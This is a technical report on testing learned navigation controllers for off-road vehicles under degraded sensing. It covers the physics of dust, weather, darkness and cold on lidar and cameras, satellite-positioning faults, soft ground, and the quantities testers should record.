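# Testing learned navigation controllers in degraded sensing and harsh terrain

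## Learned navigation controllers and the conditions they were not trained on

A learned navigation controller is software that drives a vehicle and has at least one step, between the sensors and the steering, throttle or brake, that engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Off-road vehicles, haul trucks and field robots increasingly use such controllers. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) lists construction, disaster response, forestry and defence among the fields that need vehicles able to cross rough ground on their own. Learning is attractive here because there are no lane markings to follow off the road, and a rule based on height alone treats tall grass, which a truck can push through, like a rock.

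Because a fitted step is derived from data, engineers can trust it, at most, in conditions like those the data came from. Working vehicles routinely leave those conditions. They meet dust, night, deep cold, snow and ground that gives way, and their satellite positioning (GPS and its equivalents) drops out or gives a false position. This raises two practical questions. The first is which conditions to test and how many runs to do in each. The second is whether the argument manufacturers already use to show that a conventional heavy vehicle is safe still holds, and how far, when part of the software is trained.

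### From a laser pulse to the steering

Engineers call the whole chain of driving software the autonomy stack. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical one stage by stage. It runs on a one-fifth-scale truck, also called AlphaTruck, which weighs 11–13 kg and drives itself over trails and fields at 6–10 m/s. Suppose the truck is heading for a patch of tall grass, and one of the stems reflects a pulse back to its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light.

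A lidar return gives only a distance and direction relative to the truck. To place it on the ground ahead, the software needs to know the truck's position and tilt. AlphaTruck gets these from odometry, a running estimate of distance and direction travelled. The software aligns each lidar scan with the previous one and combines the result with accelerations and rotation rates from an inertial sensor. It corrects the estimate using an existing map or, where there is none, satellite positioning. It does not use wheel rotation because the wheels slip too much at speed.

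The return then becomes a height in one cell of a grid map. Height alone would make the grass look like an obstacle, so a neural network, the first learned component in the process, identifies vegetation and surface types in the camera image, and the software adds them to the map. The result is an estimate of traversability, meaning whether the vehicle can cross that patch and how difficult or risky crossing it would be.

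The planner then generates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle commands and predicts where each would take the truck over the next two seconds, or 20 m at top speed. It scores each candidate by the ground the truck would cross and derives the next command from the best of them. The prediction uses a model of the vehicle, either a textbook formula that treats the truck as a bicycle or a second neural network, with about 600,000 parameters, fitted to driving data. Rana and colleagues found that the formula tracks as well as the network below about 4 m/s, but that the network helps at higher speeds, where slip and drift dominate. The command goes to the motor and the steering, and the truck moves, so the next pulse is emitted from a new position.

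| Stage in AlphaTruck | Output | Updates per second | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Lidar scans; inertial readings | 10; 200 | None |
| Localisation | Position and orientation | About 200 | None |
| Mapping | Height of the surrounding ground | 10 | None |
| Traversability | Surface types from the camera | 24 | Image network |
| Planning and control | Steering and throttle | 50 with the formula, 30 with the learned model | Vehicle model (optional) |

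The stack's components normally run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents the stack as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, but adds that in practice it is a network of components, each running at its own rate and using the latest output of the others.

Other teams use learning in a different part of the system. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) sorts traversability methods by whether they rely on the shape of the ground, its appearance, or what a vehicle experienced while driving over it. Its system learns bumpiness from recorded vertical acceleration divided by speed, and leaves path search and path tracking to conventional methods. These labels need no human annotator, but they exist only where a vehicle has driven. Triest and colleagues learn from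 human drivers instead. Training adjusts the cost of each map cell until the lowest-cost route is close to the one the driver took, and the network learns a speed limit for each cell from the driver's speed. Drivers usually avoid hazards such as bogs, so both kinds of data are probably scarcest for the terrain that matters most in this report.

*Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) points out that most cost maps assign each place a single value regardless of the vehicle's speed. A mildly bumpy track therefore gets a low cost, with no indication that the vehicle should slow down.

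The most integrated designs use a single network to turn images and a few readings of the vehicle's own motion directly into steering and throttle. In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained such a network entirely in a simulated desert, then ran it without further training on a full-scale off-road vehicle, although the real vehicle and terrain both differed markedly from the simulated ones. A separate planner still supplied waypoints 20 m apart. Triest and colleagues observe that engineers prefer the staged design for safety-critical applications because they can interpret its intermediate results and add safety constraints. A single network produces no map to inspect, so the tester can see only its inputs and what the vehicle did.

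### What counts as unfamiliar

As a working definition, conditions are out of distribution when they differ so much from those in the training data that we cannot infer performance under them from performance on familiar data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has not agreed on a precise definition and that authors often leave theirs implicit.

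Which conditions are familiar to a learned controller depends on its training data. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents ORAD-3D, a dataset of 57,808 frames that Min, Mei and colleagues believe is the largest for off-road driving. About 23% of the frames show darkness, 8% snow and 2% mud. In the training portion, mud appears in 369 of 39,927 frames, or less than 1%. The weather labels are sun, rain, fog and snow, with none for dust. All 145 sequences, each about 100 m long, were recorded from a Mazda passenger car, which limits how bad the ground can have been. According to the same paper, three other off-road datasets, RUGD, RELLIS-3D and GOOSE, contain no extreme weather.

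These figures don't show what any given controller encountered in training. Both Triest and colleagues and Jia and colleagues build on image networks that others had already trained on large general collections, and some of those images presumably show dust and mud. For such systems, it is hard to tell exactly which conditions fall outside the training data, and a developer who claims that a condition is "covered" should be able to identify the data that covers it.

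A model can cope with data unlike its training set and fail on data much like it, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which uses the example of an aircraft finding a runway by camera. For *Out-of-Distribution Behaviors in Dynamic Off-Road Autonomous Systems*, Caglar, Panicker and colleagues drove two small robots over grass, dirt and marsh and recorded them slipping, getting stuck and tipping over. The paper describes a controller as giving useful actions only in some subset of the situations it can reach, and says that often nobody can compute this subset. Testers therefore have to find its limits by experiment.

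### Dust, thawed mud and cold hydraulics

Three illustrations show why "unfamiliar conditions" is too coarse a label for planning tests.

Dust reduces the contrast of the camera image but does not move the track or change the correct steering. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this kind of change a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The term suits thin dust better than thick dust. When a cloud hides the track completely, even a controller trained on many dusty images could not find the route from the camera image, so the correct action is to slow down or stop.

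When frozen mud thaws, the input may hardly change. A rutted track that carries a loaded truck in January can look nearly the same to the camera in March, when the truck sinks to its axles. The same input now calls for a different action, so p(y|x) has changed. This is called concept shift. Sinha and colleagues mention that it can happen suddenly when an important feature that the model does not observe changes between training and use. For a camera, soil temperature is such a feature. More pictures of muddy tracks would not help much unless something in the data distinguished frozen tracks from thawed ones.

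Cold hydraulics change the vehicle but not the scene. Thickened oil delays the steering response, so a command timed for summer comes too late in winter. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, this is a change in p(s′|s,a), the probability of the next state given the present state and action. Sinha and colleagues describe a parallel case in which slowly degrading actuators can make a learned vehicle model's predictions dangerously inaccurate. A planner like AlphaTruck's looks ahead two seconds in steps of 0.02 s. It therefore makes 100 predictions in a row, each starting from where the last one ended, so a small error in steering response grows along the whole path.

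Real conditions mix these changes. Thawed mud also alters how the vehicle brakes and turns, and Rana and colleagues report that dirt, vegetation, rocks and ruts all do the same in ways that are hard to simulate. The distinction still matters, because success against one change is poor evidence of success against another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five components that can shift, including how a state produces an observation and how a state follows from an action. In published benchmarks and the paper's own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, and no method came first under every change. None of the studies the paper mapped had tested a shift in how states produce observations, which is the kind of shift dust causes.

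The list also includes the hardware and software on which the controller runs, which off-road test plans could easily miss. Hot weather slowed AlphaTruck's graphics processor enough to cause navigation failures, even though the network and terrain were the same.

### Permitted but absent from the data

The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of stated conditions in which a vehicle is allowed to drive itself. The European taxonomy entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (FAME, 2025) defines it as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle limited to a defined area, daylight and 25 mph.

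Developers specify a controller's operating domain in writing, but its training distribution depends on what the recordings contain, so the two may not match. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its operating domain. The domain does include rare European signs, but the detector may never have learned one that appears in only a few training images.

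A mine might permit a self-driving truck to work at night even though all its training drives took place by day. Night is then inside the truck's operating domain but outside its training distribution. If the operating rules exclude blizzards, guidance from the University of York requires the truck to detect that conditions are no longer permitted and reach a safe state, so a blizzard test should check whether it does this. At night the truck has no such requirement to stop, and it keeps driving although nobody has evidence of how it performs in the dark. Testers should first look for conditions like this, which are permitted but absent from the training data.

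Developers can close the gap between training and operating conditions by gathering the missing data, such as night data, or by narrowing the operating domain. According to Dario and colleagues, safety authorities recommend training data that represent the operating domain. The York guidance says that further restrictions may be needed where developers cannot demonstrate safety within the stated conditions. A failed night test may therefore lead to a rule against driving at night, which is good for safety but expensive for the mine.

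### Tests, interventions and the safety case

An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data, so the software's output does not affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated or real vehicle, so its errors affect what it encounters next. Open-loop tests are far cheaper and easy to repeat, but the recording shows only the situations a competent driver got into. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts this limitation first among the reasons the two kinds of test give different results. If the driver stayed on the track, the recording has no view from the edge of the ditch, where a small steering error by the controller may soon put the vehicle.

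Open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree widely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for road-driving software. Across seven methods, the distance between the predicted and the human path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score in simulation, and the method with the smallest distance error had the second-lowest driving score. An open-loop score that also counts collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight methods, though it still ranked some of them in the wrong order. The samples are small and cover only road driving, but the mismatch is no milder off-road.

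Recordings are also better for testing some changes than others. They can show that a network fails on dusty images. For thawed mud, they are useful only if someone has established whether the ground would have supported the vehicle. For cold hydraulics, replaying a winter log can show that the vehicle model predicts wrongly (Rana and colleagues check their models this way), but testing how the controller copes with the error requires letting it drive.

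Field trials usually count interventions, the moments when a person takes over or stops the vehicle. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) drove seven routes at two sites and found that adding a traversability map learned from overhead data to a planner that had used only local sensing cut interventions by about 85%. These counts are easy to collect but hard to compare between trials, because a nervous operator steps in more often. They also don't show whether the vehicle would have recovered without help.

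Test results are used as evidence in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers work out what each learned component could contribute to a hazard, set safety requirements for it, and test that it meets them. This process assumes that the vehicle stays inside its operating domain. Conventional safety arguments work well for some parts of a vehicle with learned components. AlphaTruck's emergency stop, for example, runs on dedicated hardware and cuts motor power when the radio link drops, and an engineer can analyse that circuit without knowing anything about neural networks. But when a network classifies thawed mud as firm ground, no part has broken, and it is far from obvious which part of the conventional argument would catch the error.

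## What dust, darkness, cold and loss of satellite positioning do to sensors and vehicles

Dust, darkness, cold and poor satellite reception corrupt a vehicle's sensor measurements or change how it responds to commands. They differ in this from thawed mud, which can mislead a controller even when all its sensors work perfectly. A tester who knows the mechanism can predict which fault will reach the software and how severe the condition must be to cause it. For lidar in dust and rain, physics and bench measurements provide much of what is needed for that prediction. For cold and soft ground, theory gives mainly the form of the effect, and its size depends heavily on the particular vehicle.

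### The lidar equation

The light a lidar receives from a solid target weakens with distance and with whatever in the air absorbs or scatters it. Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011), in *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*, set out the physics that later weather models use. Goodin, Carruth and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS*, reduce it to a short form:

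P ∝ ρ · exp(−2αR) / R²

P is the received power, ρ the target's reflectivity and R its distance. The extinction coefficient, α, is the rate at which light weakens per metre of air. The exponent contains a 2 because the pulse travels to the target and back. If dust fills only part of the path, the exponent uses only the length of the dusty part.

A dust cloud 5 m thick with α = 0.1 per metre has an optical depth, the product of α and thickness, of 0.5. Its transmittance, the share of light that gets through one way, is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. After the round trip, exp(−2 × 0.5) = exp(−1), or about 37%, of the light remains.

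The same equation converts a lidar's data-sheet range into a range in dust. Manufacturers usually quote the maximum range for a surface that reflects 90% of the light, and Goodin and colleagues use that figure to estimate the weakest signal the sensor can detect. A lidar rated at 120 m would detect a surface of 10% reflectivity at up to 40 m in clear air, but only up to about 17 m in uniform dust with α = 0.05 per metre. That is less than the 20 m that AlphaTruck, the small truck described earlier, covers at top speed within its planner's two-second horizon.

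In heavy snow, lidar loses dark objects before bright ones. *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), a simulation study, compared a white car reflecting 80% of the light with a black one reflecting 4%. In clear air, the calculated detection limits were about 240 m and 60 m. With the cars 23 m away in simulated snowfall, the lidar lost the white car at 28 mm/h and the black one at 10 mm/h. Off the road, wet coal, tyres and dark mud probably have reflectivities closer to the black car's, so a test that uses only a bright target will overstate the sensor's performance.

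### What a lidar reports in dust

Weakened light is only half the problem, because dust also reflects some of the pulse back. Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, tested a commercial lidar in dust and found four behaviours, which they explain by the shape of the returning pulse. For a sensor that reports one range per pulse, reasoning from pulse shape gives four cases, though these may not match the paper's own divisions exactly:

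- The reflection from thin dust stays below the detection threshold. The sensor reports the target at the right distance, only fainter.
- The dust reflects enough light to register, and the sensor selects that echo. The map gains an obstacle that does not exist and loses whatever stands behind it.
- Dust and target lie so close together that their echoes merge, and the reported distance falls between them.
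- Neither echo reaches the threshold. The map has a gap, which software may treat as unknown ground or, more dangerously, as free space.

Echoes merge only when they are close together. *Sensor and Environment Physics in the Virtual Autonomous Navigation Environment (VANE)* (Carrillo, Goodin and Fernandez, 2020) describes a US Army sensor simulator that averages nearby echoes, typically those within 1–3 m of each other.

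Phillips and colleagues found that when a lidar measures dust, it measures the leading edge of the cloud, so the false returns are not random speckle and can form something like a surface. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a tunnel test in which dust appeared in the data much as a wall would, always the same distance ahead, and the vehicle kept trying to avoid it.

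Goodin, Durst and colleagues (2013), in *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust*, measured two common types of ground-based lidar in the laboratory and the field. The dust cloud's optical depth accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the probability of a return from the dust (R² > 0.95). Carrillo and colleagues turn this into a rule for VANE. The probability rises linearly with optical depth up to a threshold, typically 0.1–0.3, beyond which every pulse returns from the dust and none from anything behind it. With a threshold of 0.2, a cloud of optical depth 0.05 would produce false returns from a quarter of the pulses.

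The measurements in *When the Dust Settles* are more encouraging. Dust began to affect readings when transmittance fell below 71–74%, though the paper calls this figure quite variable. The lidar could still measure the distance to a poorly reflecting target at 6% transmittance, and to a retroreflector (a surface that sends light straight back to its source) at 2%. If these are one-way figures, the effect started at an optical depth of 0.30–0.34, where VANE's rule has already replaced every return with dust. The 5 m cloud in the example above would hide everything in VANE, but it would let through more than enough light for the lidar tested in the paper. Different sensors, or different ways of choosing between echoes, might explain the difference. VANE's users have to supply the threshold themselves, and it seems worth measuring it for each lidar model rather than taking a value from the typical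 range.

A dust cloud's distance from a lidar affects detection, as does its density. Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*, released flour, cement and calcium carbonate in a garage, with a car 16 m and a truck 40 m from two lidars. Both vehicles remained detectable through a thin cloud 6 m from the sensors, but a dense cloud at the same distance hid them completely. Reflection was strongest from the front of the cloud and weakened as the cloud moved away from the sensor, which agrees with Phillips and colleagues' finding that dust matters less at long range. Dust tests should therefore fix both the cloud's density and its distance from the sensor.

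Sensor settings also change the outcome. In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) tested lidar on a large dump truck fitted with Autoware, an open-source driving stack written mainly for public roads. When they set the lidar to report the strongest echo, nearby dust dominated the data. Setting it to report the last echo, which comes from the farthest detectable surface, preserved much more of the ground and the objects behind the cloud. Two vehicles with the same lidar could get quite different results in the same dust, so testers need to record which echo the lidar reports (its return mode) along with the sensor model.

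Otsuki and colleagues then filter the remaining dust by brightness. The software flags faint points separately for each lidar, because brightness scales differ between models. It keeps the flagged points while it estimates the ground surface, then deletes those that are not part of the ground. In their test, cones and a mannequin behind the dust stayed bright enough for the filter to keep them. But ground behind dust also came back faint, so faint points are not always dust. A dark rock or a muddy person behind the same cloud might be faint enough for the filter to delete. Dust tests should include dark targets for this reason too.

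Testers would do better to measure transmittance than the mass of dust in the air, because the conversion from mass to extinction depends on the type of dust. Carrillo and colleagues cite a published value of about 650 m² per kilogram for fine atmospheric dust, but use 2,600 for dust raised by vehicles because it looked more realistic in a visual comparison with field tests. An α of 0.1 per metre therefore corresponds to 154 milligrams of dust per cubic metre with the first value and 38 with the second.

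Formulas for dust storms may not suit haul roads, because vehicles throw up much coarser and denser clouds than storms carry. In *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather*, Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025) calculate an attenuation coefficient (α) of 0.0488 per metre for a dust storm with 100 m visibility, against 0.0391 for fog with the same visibility. Over 20 m and back, that leaves 14% of the light in dust and 21% in fog. They had no lidar measurements in dust to check the calculation.

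The amount of dust depends on the vehicle's weight and the road surface. In the emission formula that VANE uses, dust per mile rises with the square root of vehicle weight, so a truck four times as heavy raises twice as much. Dust also increases with the amount of silt in the surface, and halving the moisture adds about a third. The same haul road could therefore be an easy test the morning after rain and a severe one by late afternoon as the surface dries.

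### Fog, rain and snow

Fog is the easiest of these conditions to reproduce. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes a practical method of recording the targets in clear air, filling a chamber with fog until visibility is 10 m, then logging lidar data and visibility as the fog clears, so that one run covers the whole range of severity. Alavi and colleagues found that their simulation agreed closely with published chamber tests of this sort. For a bright target 23 m away, the number of lidar points stayed roughly constant once visibility exceeded 40 m. In the companion study of white and black cars, the black car at the same distance returned no points when visibility was below 140 m.

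The lidar equation accounts for most of that gap. If the extinction coefficient α is inversely proportional to visibility, then ρ · exp(−2αR), where ρ is the target's reflectivity and R its range, is about 0.01 for both the bright target at 40 m visibility and the black car at 140 m. The sensor receives almost the same signal in both cases, so whether a given fog prevents detection depends on what the vehicle needs to detect.

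Rain is harder to specify. VANE's developers first tried a published formula, α = 0.063R^0.37, where R now means the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. The formula did not reproduce the loss of range that Rasshofer and colleagues had measured, so the developers fitted α = 0.003R instead. Goodin and colleagues fitted their rain model to different measurements and got α = 0.01R^0.6. In heavy rain of 25 mm/h, the two fitted formulas nearly agree, at 0.075 and 0.069 per metre. In light rain of 1 mm/h, they differ more than threefold, and the published formula gives 21 times the value from VANE's fitted formula.

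Drop size is probably part of the reason. Alavi and colleagues point out that many small drops scatter more light than a few large ones carrying the same amount of water. A sprinkler with the right rainfall rate but the wrong drop size would therefore not scatter light as real rain does.

Rain can shorten a lidar's maximum range without affecting how far away it detects an obstacle. In VANE, a lidar with a maximum range of about 119 m in the dry reached 74 m in rain of 6.4 mm/h and 40 m at 25.4 mm/h. But when Goodin and colleagues simulated a vehicle approaching a concrete barrier 1 m high, the detection distance did not change until the rain reached 17 mm/h, and it changed by only 6 m at 45 mm/h. In lighter rain, the spacing of the laser beams and the detection software limited the detection distance. This result may not hold for a rock on a haul road, which is a smaller target than the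 barrier.

Both rain models leave out false returns from raindrops, because earlier studies had found them very unlikely. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), however, reports that in bad weather the nearest lidar points lay very close to the sensor, where the lidar was detecting droplets or fog, and that the number of ground detections fell. Carrillo and colleagues note that automotive software often discards points closer than 5 m. This removes most of the points from droplets, but on a machine working close to people it could also remove points from a person.

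The effects of snow have been modeled more than measured. Dry snow blocks more light than wet snow at the same precipitation rate, because its lower density means more flakes. The snowfall limits given above for white and black cars are predictions, and Alavi and colleagues found no real experiment to compare them with. In *Modeling Light Detection and Ranging (LiDAR) Response in Snowy Environments*, Brady, Meyer and colleagues (2025) are adding snow to VANE. They include both flakes that hide targets and flakes that return a signal of their own, but describe their results as preliminary.

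*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) observes that current simulation models often include only the weakening of the signal and omit secondary effects such as drops on the sensor, clutter and changes in how targets reflect. Water on the sensor may explain why, in the chamber data that Alavi and colleagues used, one lidar lost about 60% of its points on the target in rain above 100 mm/h while another lost almost none. They suggest that water running down the lidar's window may have deflected the beam, or that the artificial rain was uneven.

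### Cameras, thermal cameras and radar in the same cloud

In VANE's model of a daytime camera, light from the scene crosses the dust once, and the dust also scatters sunlight towards the lens. For the 5 m cloud, 61% of the scene's contrast remains, under a pale haze. That is better than the lidar's 37%, but a lidar can separate dust from target by the time each echo arrives. A camera adds all the light together in each pixel, so once a thick cloud has hidden the track in noise, later processing cannot recover it.

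Rain leaves streaks that differ from frame to frame, so software that compares several frames can suppress some of them. Carrillo and colleagues treat the streaks in each frame as independent at 30–60 frames per second, and make them brighten dark backgrounds more than light ones. Mud on the lens stays in the same place, which makes it easier to recognise, but averaging frames cannot remove it.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects emit, at wavelengths of roughly 10 micrometres, so they need no daylight. This radiation passes through fine smoke more easily than visible light does. VANE models vehicle dust with particles of up to 30 micrometres, some larger than these wavelengths, so the advantage should shrink in coarse dust. Thermal contrast also fades when the ground and the objects on it reach the same temperature, as often happens around dawn and dusk.

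Radar waves are far longer than a dust grain, so most of the signal passes through the cloud. Mining Technology describes trials of two laser scanners and a 95 GHz radar for mining, and calls radar robust in heavy mist, rain and dense dust. It describes the radar's accuracy as relatively low but sufficient to pick out structure and large objects. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* reports measurement drives in which rain also affected lidar significantly more than radar. A radar may therefore detect a truck behind the dust without resolving the rut in front of it, so a vehicle is not dust-tolerant just because one of its sensors still works.

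### Darkness

Camera images are noisier in the dark because photons arrive at random and fewer of them reach each pixel. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N. The noise is therefore 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, which is enough to hide the slight change in brightness that marks the edge of a rut. The camera's electronics also add noise, which matters most when the signal is weak.

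A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image when the camera moves. Suppose a vehicle pitches at 30° per second on rough ground and its camera spreads a 60° view over 1,200 pixels. The image shifts 0.6 pixels during a 1-millisecond daytime exposure and 12 pixels during a 20-millisecond night exposure, which makes small stones disappear. A night test on a smooth road will miss most of this blur because it results from darkness and rough ground together.

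Headlamps help only at short range, because the light on a surface 40 m away is one-sixteenth of that at 10 m. In dust, the light also crosses the cloud twice, as a lidar pulse does, so the 5 m cloud that left 61% of the contrast by day leaves 37% of the light by night. The dust nearest the lamps also glows brightest, causing glare. Dust at night is therefore worse than separate tests of dust and darkness would suggest. Mounting the lamps away from the camera reduces the glare.

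Darkness does not harm lidar and can even help it, since the sensor supplies its own light. *All Weather Perception* (2016) found that lidar improved in the dark because there was less sunlight to interfere with it. Poor lighting made classification with a camera and radar worse than with lidar and radar. In a stack like AlphaTruck's, the height map would still work at night, but the learned vegetation labels might not. If the labels failed, the truck would have an accurate map of the grass but no good way to tell it from rock.

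### Cold

Automated driving on roads has provided less experience of cold than one might expect. *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases* notes that one production motorway assistant is unavailable at low temperatures, at night, in precipitation and in fog. A truck in an Arctic mine has to operate through the winter, and cold affects several of its components at once.

In the cold, batteries deliver less usable energy because their internal resistance rises. A sudden load, such as a steering motor starting, can then lower the voltage enough to restart a computer. The software loses its position estimate and map, even though no sensor has failed. Charging a lithium-ion cell below freezing can also deposit metallic lithium inside it and cause permanent damage.

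Frost forms when moist air meets a colder lens or sensor cover, and snow thrown up by the wheels can freeze there. A lidar pulse crosses the cover twice, so if frost lets 70% of the light through each way, the sensor receives 49% of the light it would receive through a clean cover, and its range in clear air falls by 30%. Patchy ice may be worse, because it can completely block one sector while the average across the cover still looks acceptable. Mud causes the same problem in summer, and Otsuki and colleagues list it as a difference between construction sites and public roads.

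Inertial sensors have a bias, a small false reading when nothing is moving, that changes with temperature. Odometry accumulates this bias over time. A gyroscope bias of 0.01° per second turns the estimated heading by 2° in 200 seconds, and an uncorrected acceleration bias of 0.01 m/s² produces an 18 m position error in one minute. Manufacturers compensate for temperature, but a sensor also warms itself after it is switched on. The first minutes after a cold start are therefore worth testing separately, since a vehicle that has been running all day in the same cold may show no fault.

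Tyres lose pressure as the air inside them cools. A tyre filled to 700 kPa at 20 °C would read about 540 kPa at −40 °C if its volume stayed the same. If the lower pressure reduces the tyre's effective radius by 1%, wheel odometry overstates the distance travelled by about 1%. Cold also stiffens the rubber, which changes grip.

Cold thickens hydraulic oil, which delays steering and braking. Otsuki and colleagues report that hydraulic machines already have longer delays and less regular responses than road vehicles, even without the effect of cold. At 10 m/s, a vehicle with an extra steering delay of 0.2 seconds travels another 2 m before its wheels begin to turn. Engineers can measure this delay for one steering system in a chamber at −40 °C, where they can also measure voltage, bias and frost.

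### Satellite positioning

"Loss of GPS" covers several faults that give the software quite different inputs. In an outage, the receiver stops giving a position. The software can detect that the measurement is missing, but it has to estimate position from odometry alone. If odometry drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, the error after a kilometre is 10 m, which is more than the width of many tracks.

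Tree canopy weakens satellite signals, and pit walls block and reflect them. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite using the signal's travel time, so a reflected signal makes the satellite appear farther away. If one pit wall hides a satellite 45° above the horizon and the opposite wall, 20 m from the truck, reflects its signal, the signal travels about 28 m farther. The resulting position error depends on the other satellites and changes as the truck moves.

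Jamming masks satellite signals with radio noise. This is easy to do because a GPS signal reaches the ground with a power of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Weak jamming makes the position noisier, and strong jamming causes an outage. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver may report a wrong position as precise and show no fault. A sudden jump of 50 m is easy to catch by comparing the position with odometry. A false position that moves away at 0.1 m/s, reaching an error of 6 m after a minute, is harder to catch because it resembles ordinary drift.

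A vehicle can start with the wrong heading even when satellite reception is perfect. A single antenna on a stationary vehicle gives a position but no direction. The software must get the heading from a compass (which a steel body can disturb), a stored value, or two antennas. With antennas 1 m apart, an error of 35 mm in their relative position shifts the heading by 2°. If the vehicle drives 100 m on that heading without correction, it ends up 100 × sin 2° = 3.5 m off course. The same error rotates every lidar point around the vehicle, so a rock 50 m ahead appears 1.7 m to one side.

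| Fault | Receiver output | Error that reaches the software |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | No position | Odometry drift grows with distance |
| Canopy or pit-wall reflection | Position, often with a poor quality estimate | Errors that change from place to place |
| Jamming | Noisy position, then none | Noise, then drift |
| Spoofing | Plausible position with good quality | A false jump or slow displacement |
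| Wrong heading at start-up | Correct position | A rotated path and map |

Switching off the satellite receiver tests only the first of these faults, a missing measurement, which software can respond to more easily than a false one.

Matching lidar data to a map, the usual backup for satellite positioning, may work poorly in the places that need it. Otsuki and colleagues note that satellite positioning is generally reliable under the open sky of a construction site, but digging and dumping keep changing the terrain and leave few distinctive features to match. Losing satellite positioning there could be more serious than losing it on a city street lined with buildings.

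### Soft and broken ground

A wheel sinks until the ground beneath it can carry the load. Bekker's equation, a standard approximation in off-road engineering, relates pressure p to sinkage z as p = k·zⁿ, where n depends on the soil and k depends on both the soil and the width of the contact patch. If n is 0.5, as it can be in soft clay, doubling the pressure makes the wheel sink four times as deep. An empty truck may therefore cross a patch of ground that stops the same truck when loaded, even though the lidar map would look identical both times.

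Sinking wheels push against the soil in front of them and begin to slip. Slip is 1 − v/(rω), where v is the vehicle's true speed, r the wheel radius and ω the wheel's rotation rate. At 30% slip, wheel odometry records 100 m when the vehicle has moved 70 m. At 100% slip, the wheels turn but the vehicle does not move, so software that relies on wheel odometry would report steady progress. Slip also weakens steering, which makes the planner's predictions wrong when the vehicle has the least room to manoeuvre.

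Each pass can deepen the ruts until the underside of the vehicle touches the ground between them. Otsuki and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that can drive through a rut 30 cm deep but should avoid a rock 30 cm high. They add that the right decision depends on the vehicle's geometry, payload and motion, so a fixed map cannot record it. Repeated passes over soft ground also change the test, so testers who repeat a run on the same line need to count passes or move to fresh ground.

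Rough ground also causes sensor errors. Otsuki and colleagues list strong vibration as a source of inertial error and say that lidar data must be corrected when vertical shaking is severe. A vehicle pitching at 20° per second tilts by 2° during a 0.1-second lidar sweep. Without correction, this shifts the apparent height of the ground 20 m away by 0.7 m, enough to create a false bank or hide a real one.

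### Quantities to record

Descriptions such as "dusty" or "very cold" are too vague for anyone to repeat a test. Most of the mechanisms above depend on a quantity that testers can measure at the site, on the vehicle or in a chamber.

| Condition | Measurable quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Transmittance over a stated path | % |
| Dust | Distance from sensor to cloud | m |
| Dusty road surface | Silt content; moisture | % by mass |
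| Fog | Visibility | m |
| Rain | Rainfall rate; drop diameter | mm/h; mm |
| Falling snow | Precipitation rate; visibility | mm/h; m |
| Targets in any of these | Reflectivity at the lidar's wavelength | % |
| Frost, ice or mud on a sensor | One-way transmission; area covered | % |
| Darkness | Light on the ground; camera exposure | lux; ms |
| Cold | Air and component temperature; time at that temperature | °C; h |
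| Cold battery | Lowest voltage under load | V |
| Cold inertial sensor | Gyroscope bias; acceleration bias | °/s; m/s² |
| Cold tyres | Inflation pressure | kPa |
| Cold hydraulics | Delay from command to wheel movement | ms |
| Satellite outage | Duration; distance driven | s; m |
| Canopy or pit-wall reflection | Position error against a surveyed point | m |
| Jamming | Ratio of signal to noise density | dB-Hz |
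| Spoofing | False displacement; its rate of growth | m; m/s |
| Wrong heading at start-up | Heading error | ° |
| Soft ground | Resistance to a cone pushed into the soil | kPa |
| Soft ground | Sinkage; wheel slip | mm; % |
| Ruts | Depth; number of earlier passages | mm; count |
| Broken ground | Pitch and roll rate; vertical acceleration | °/s; m/s² |

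## Tests on recorded sensor data

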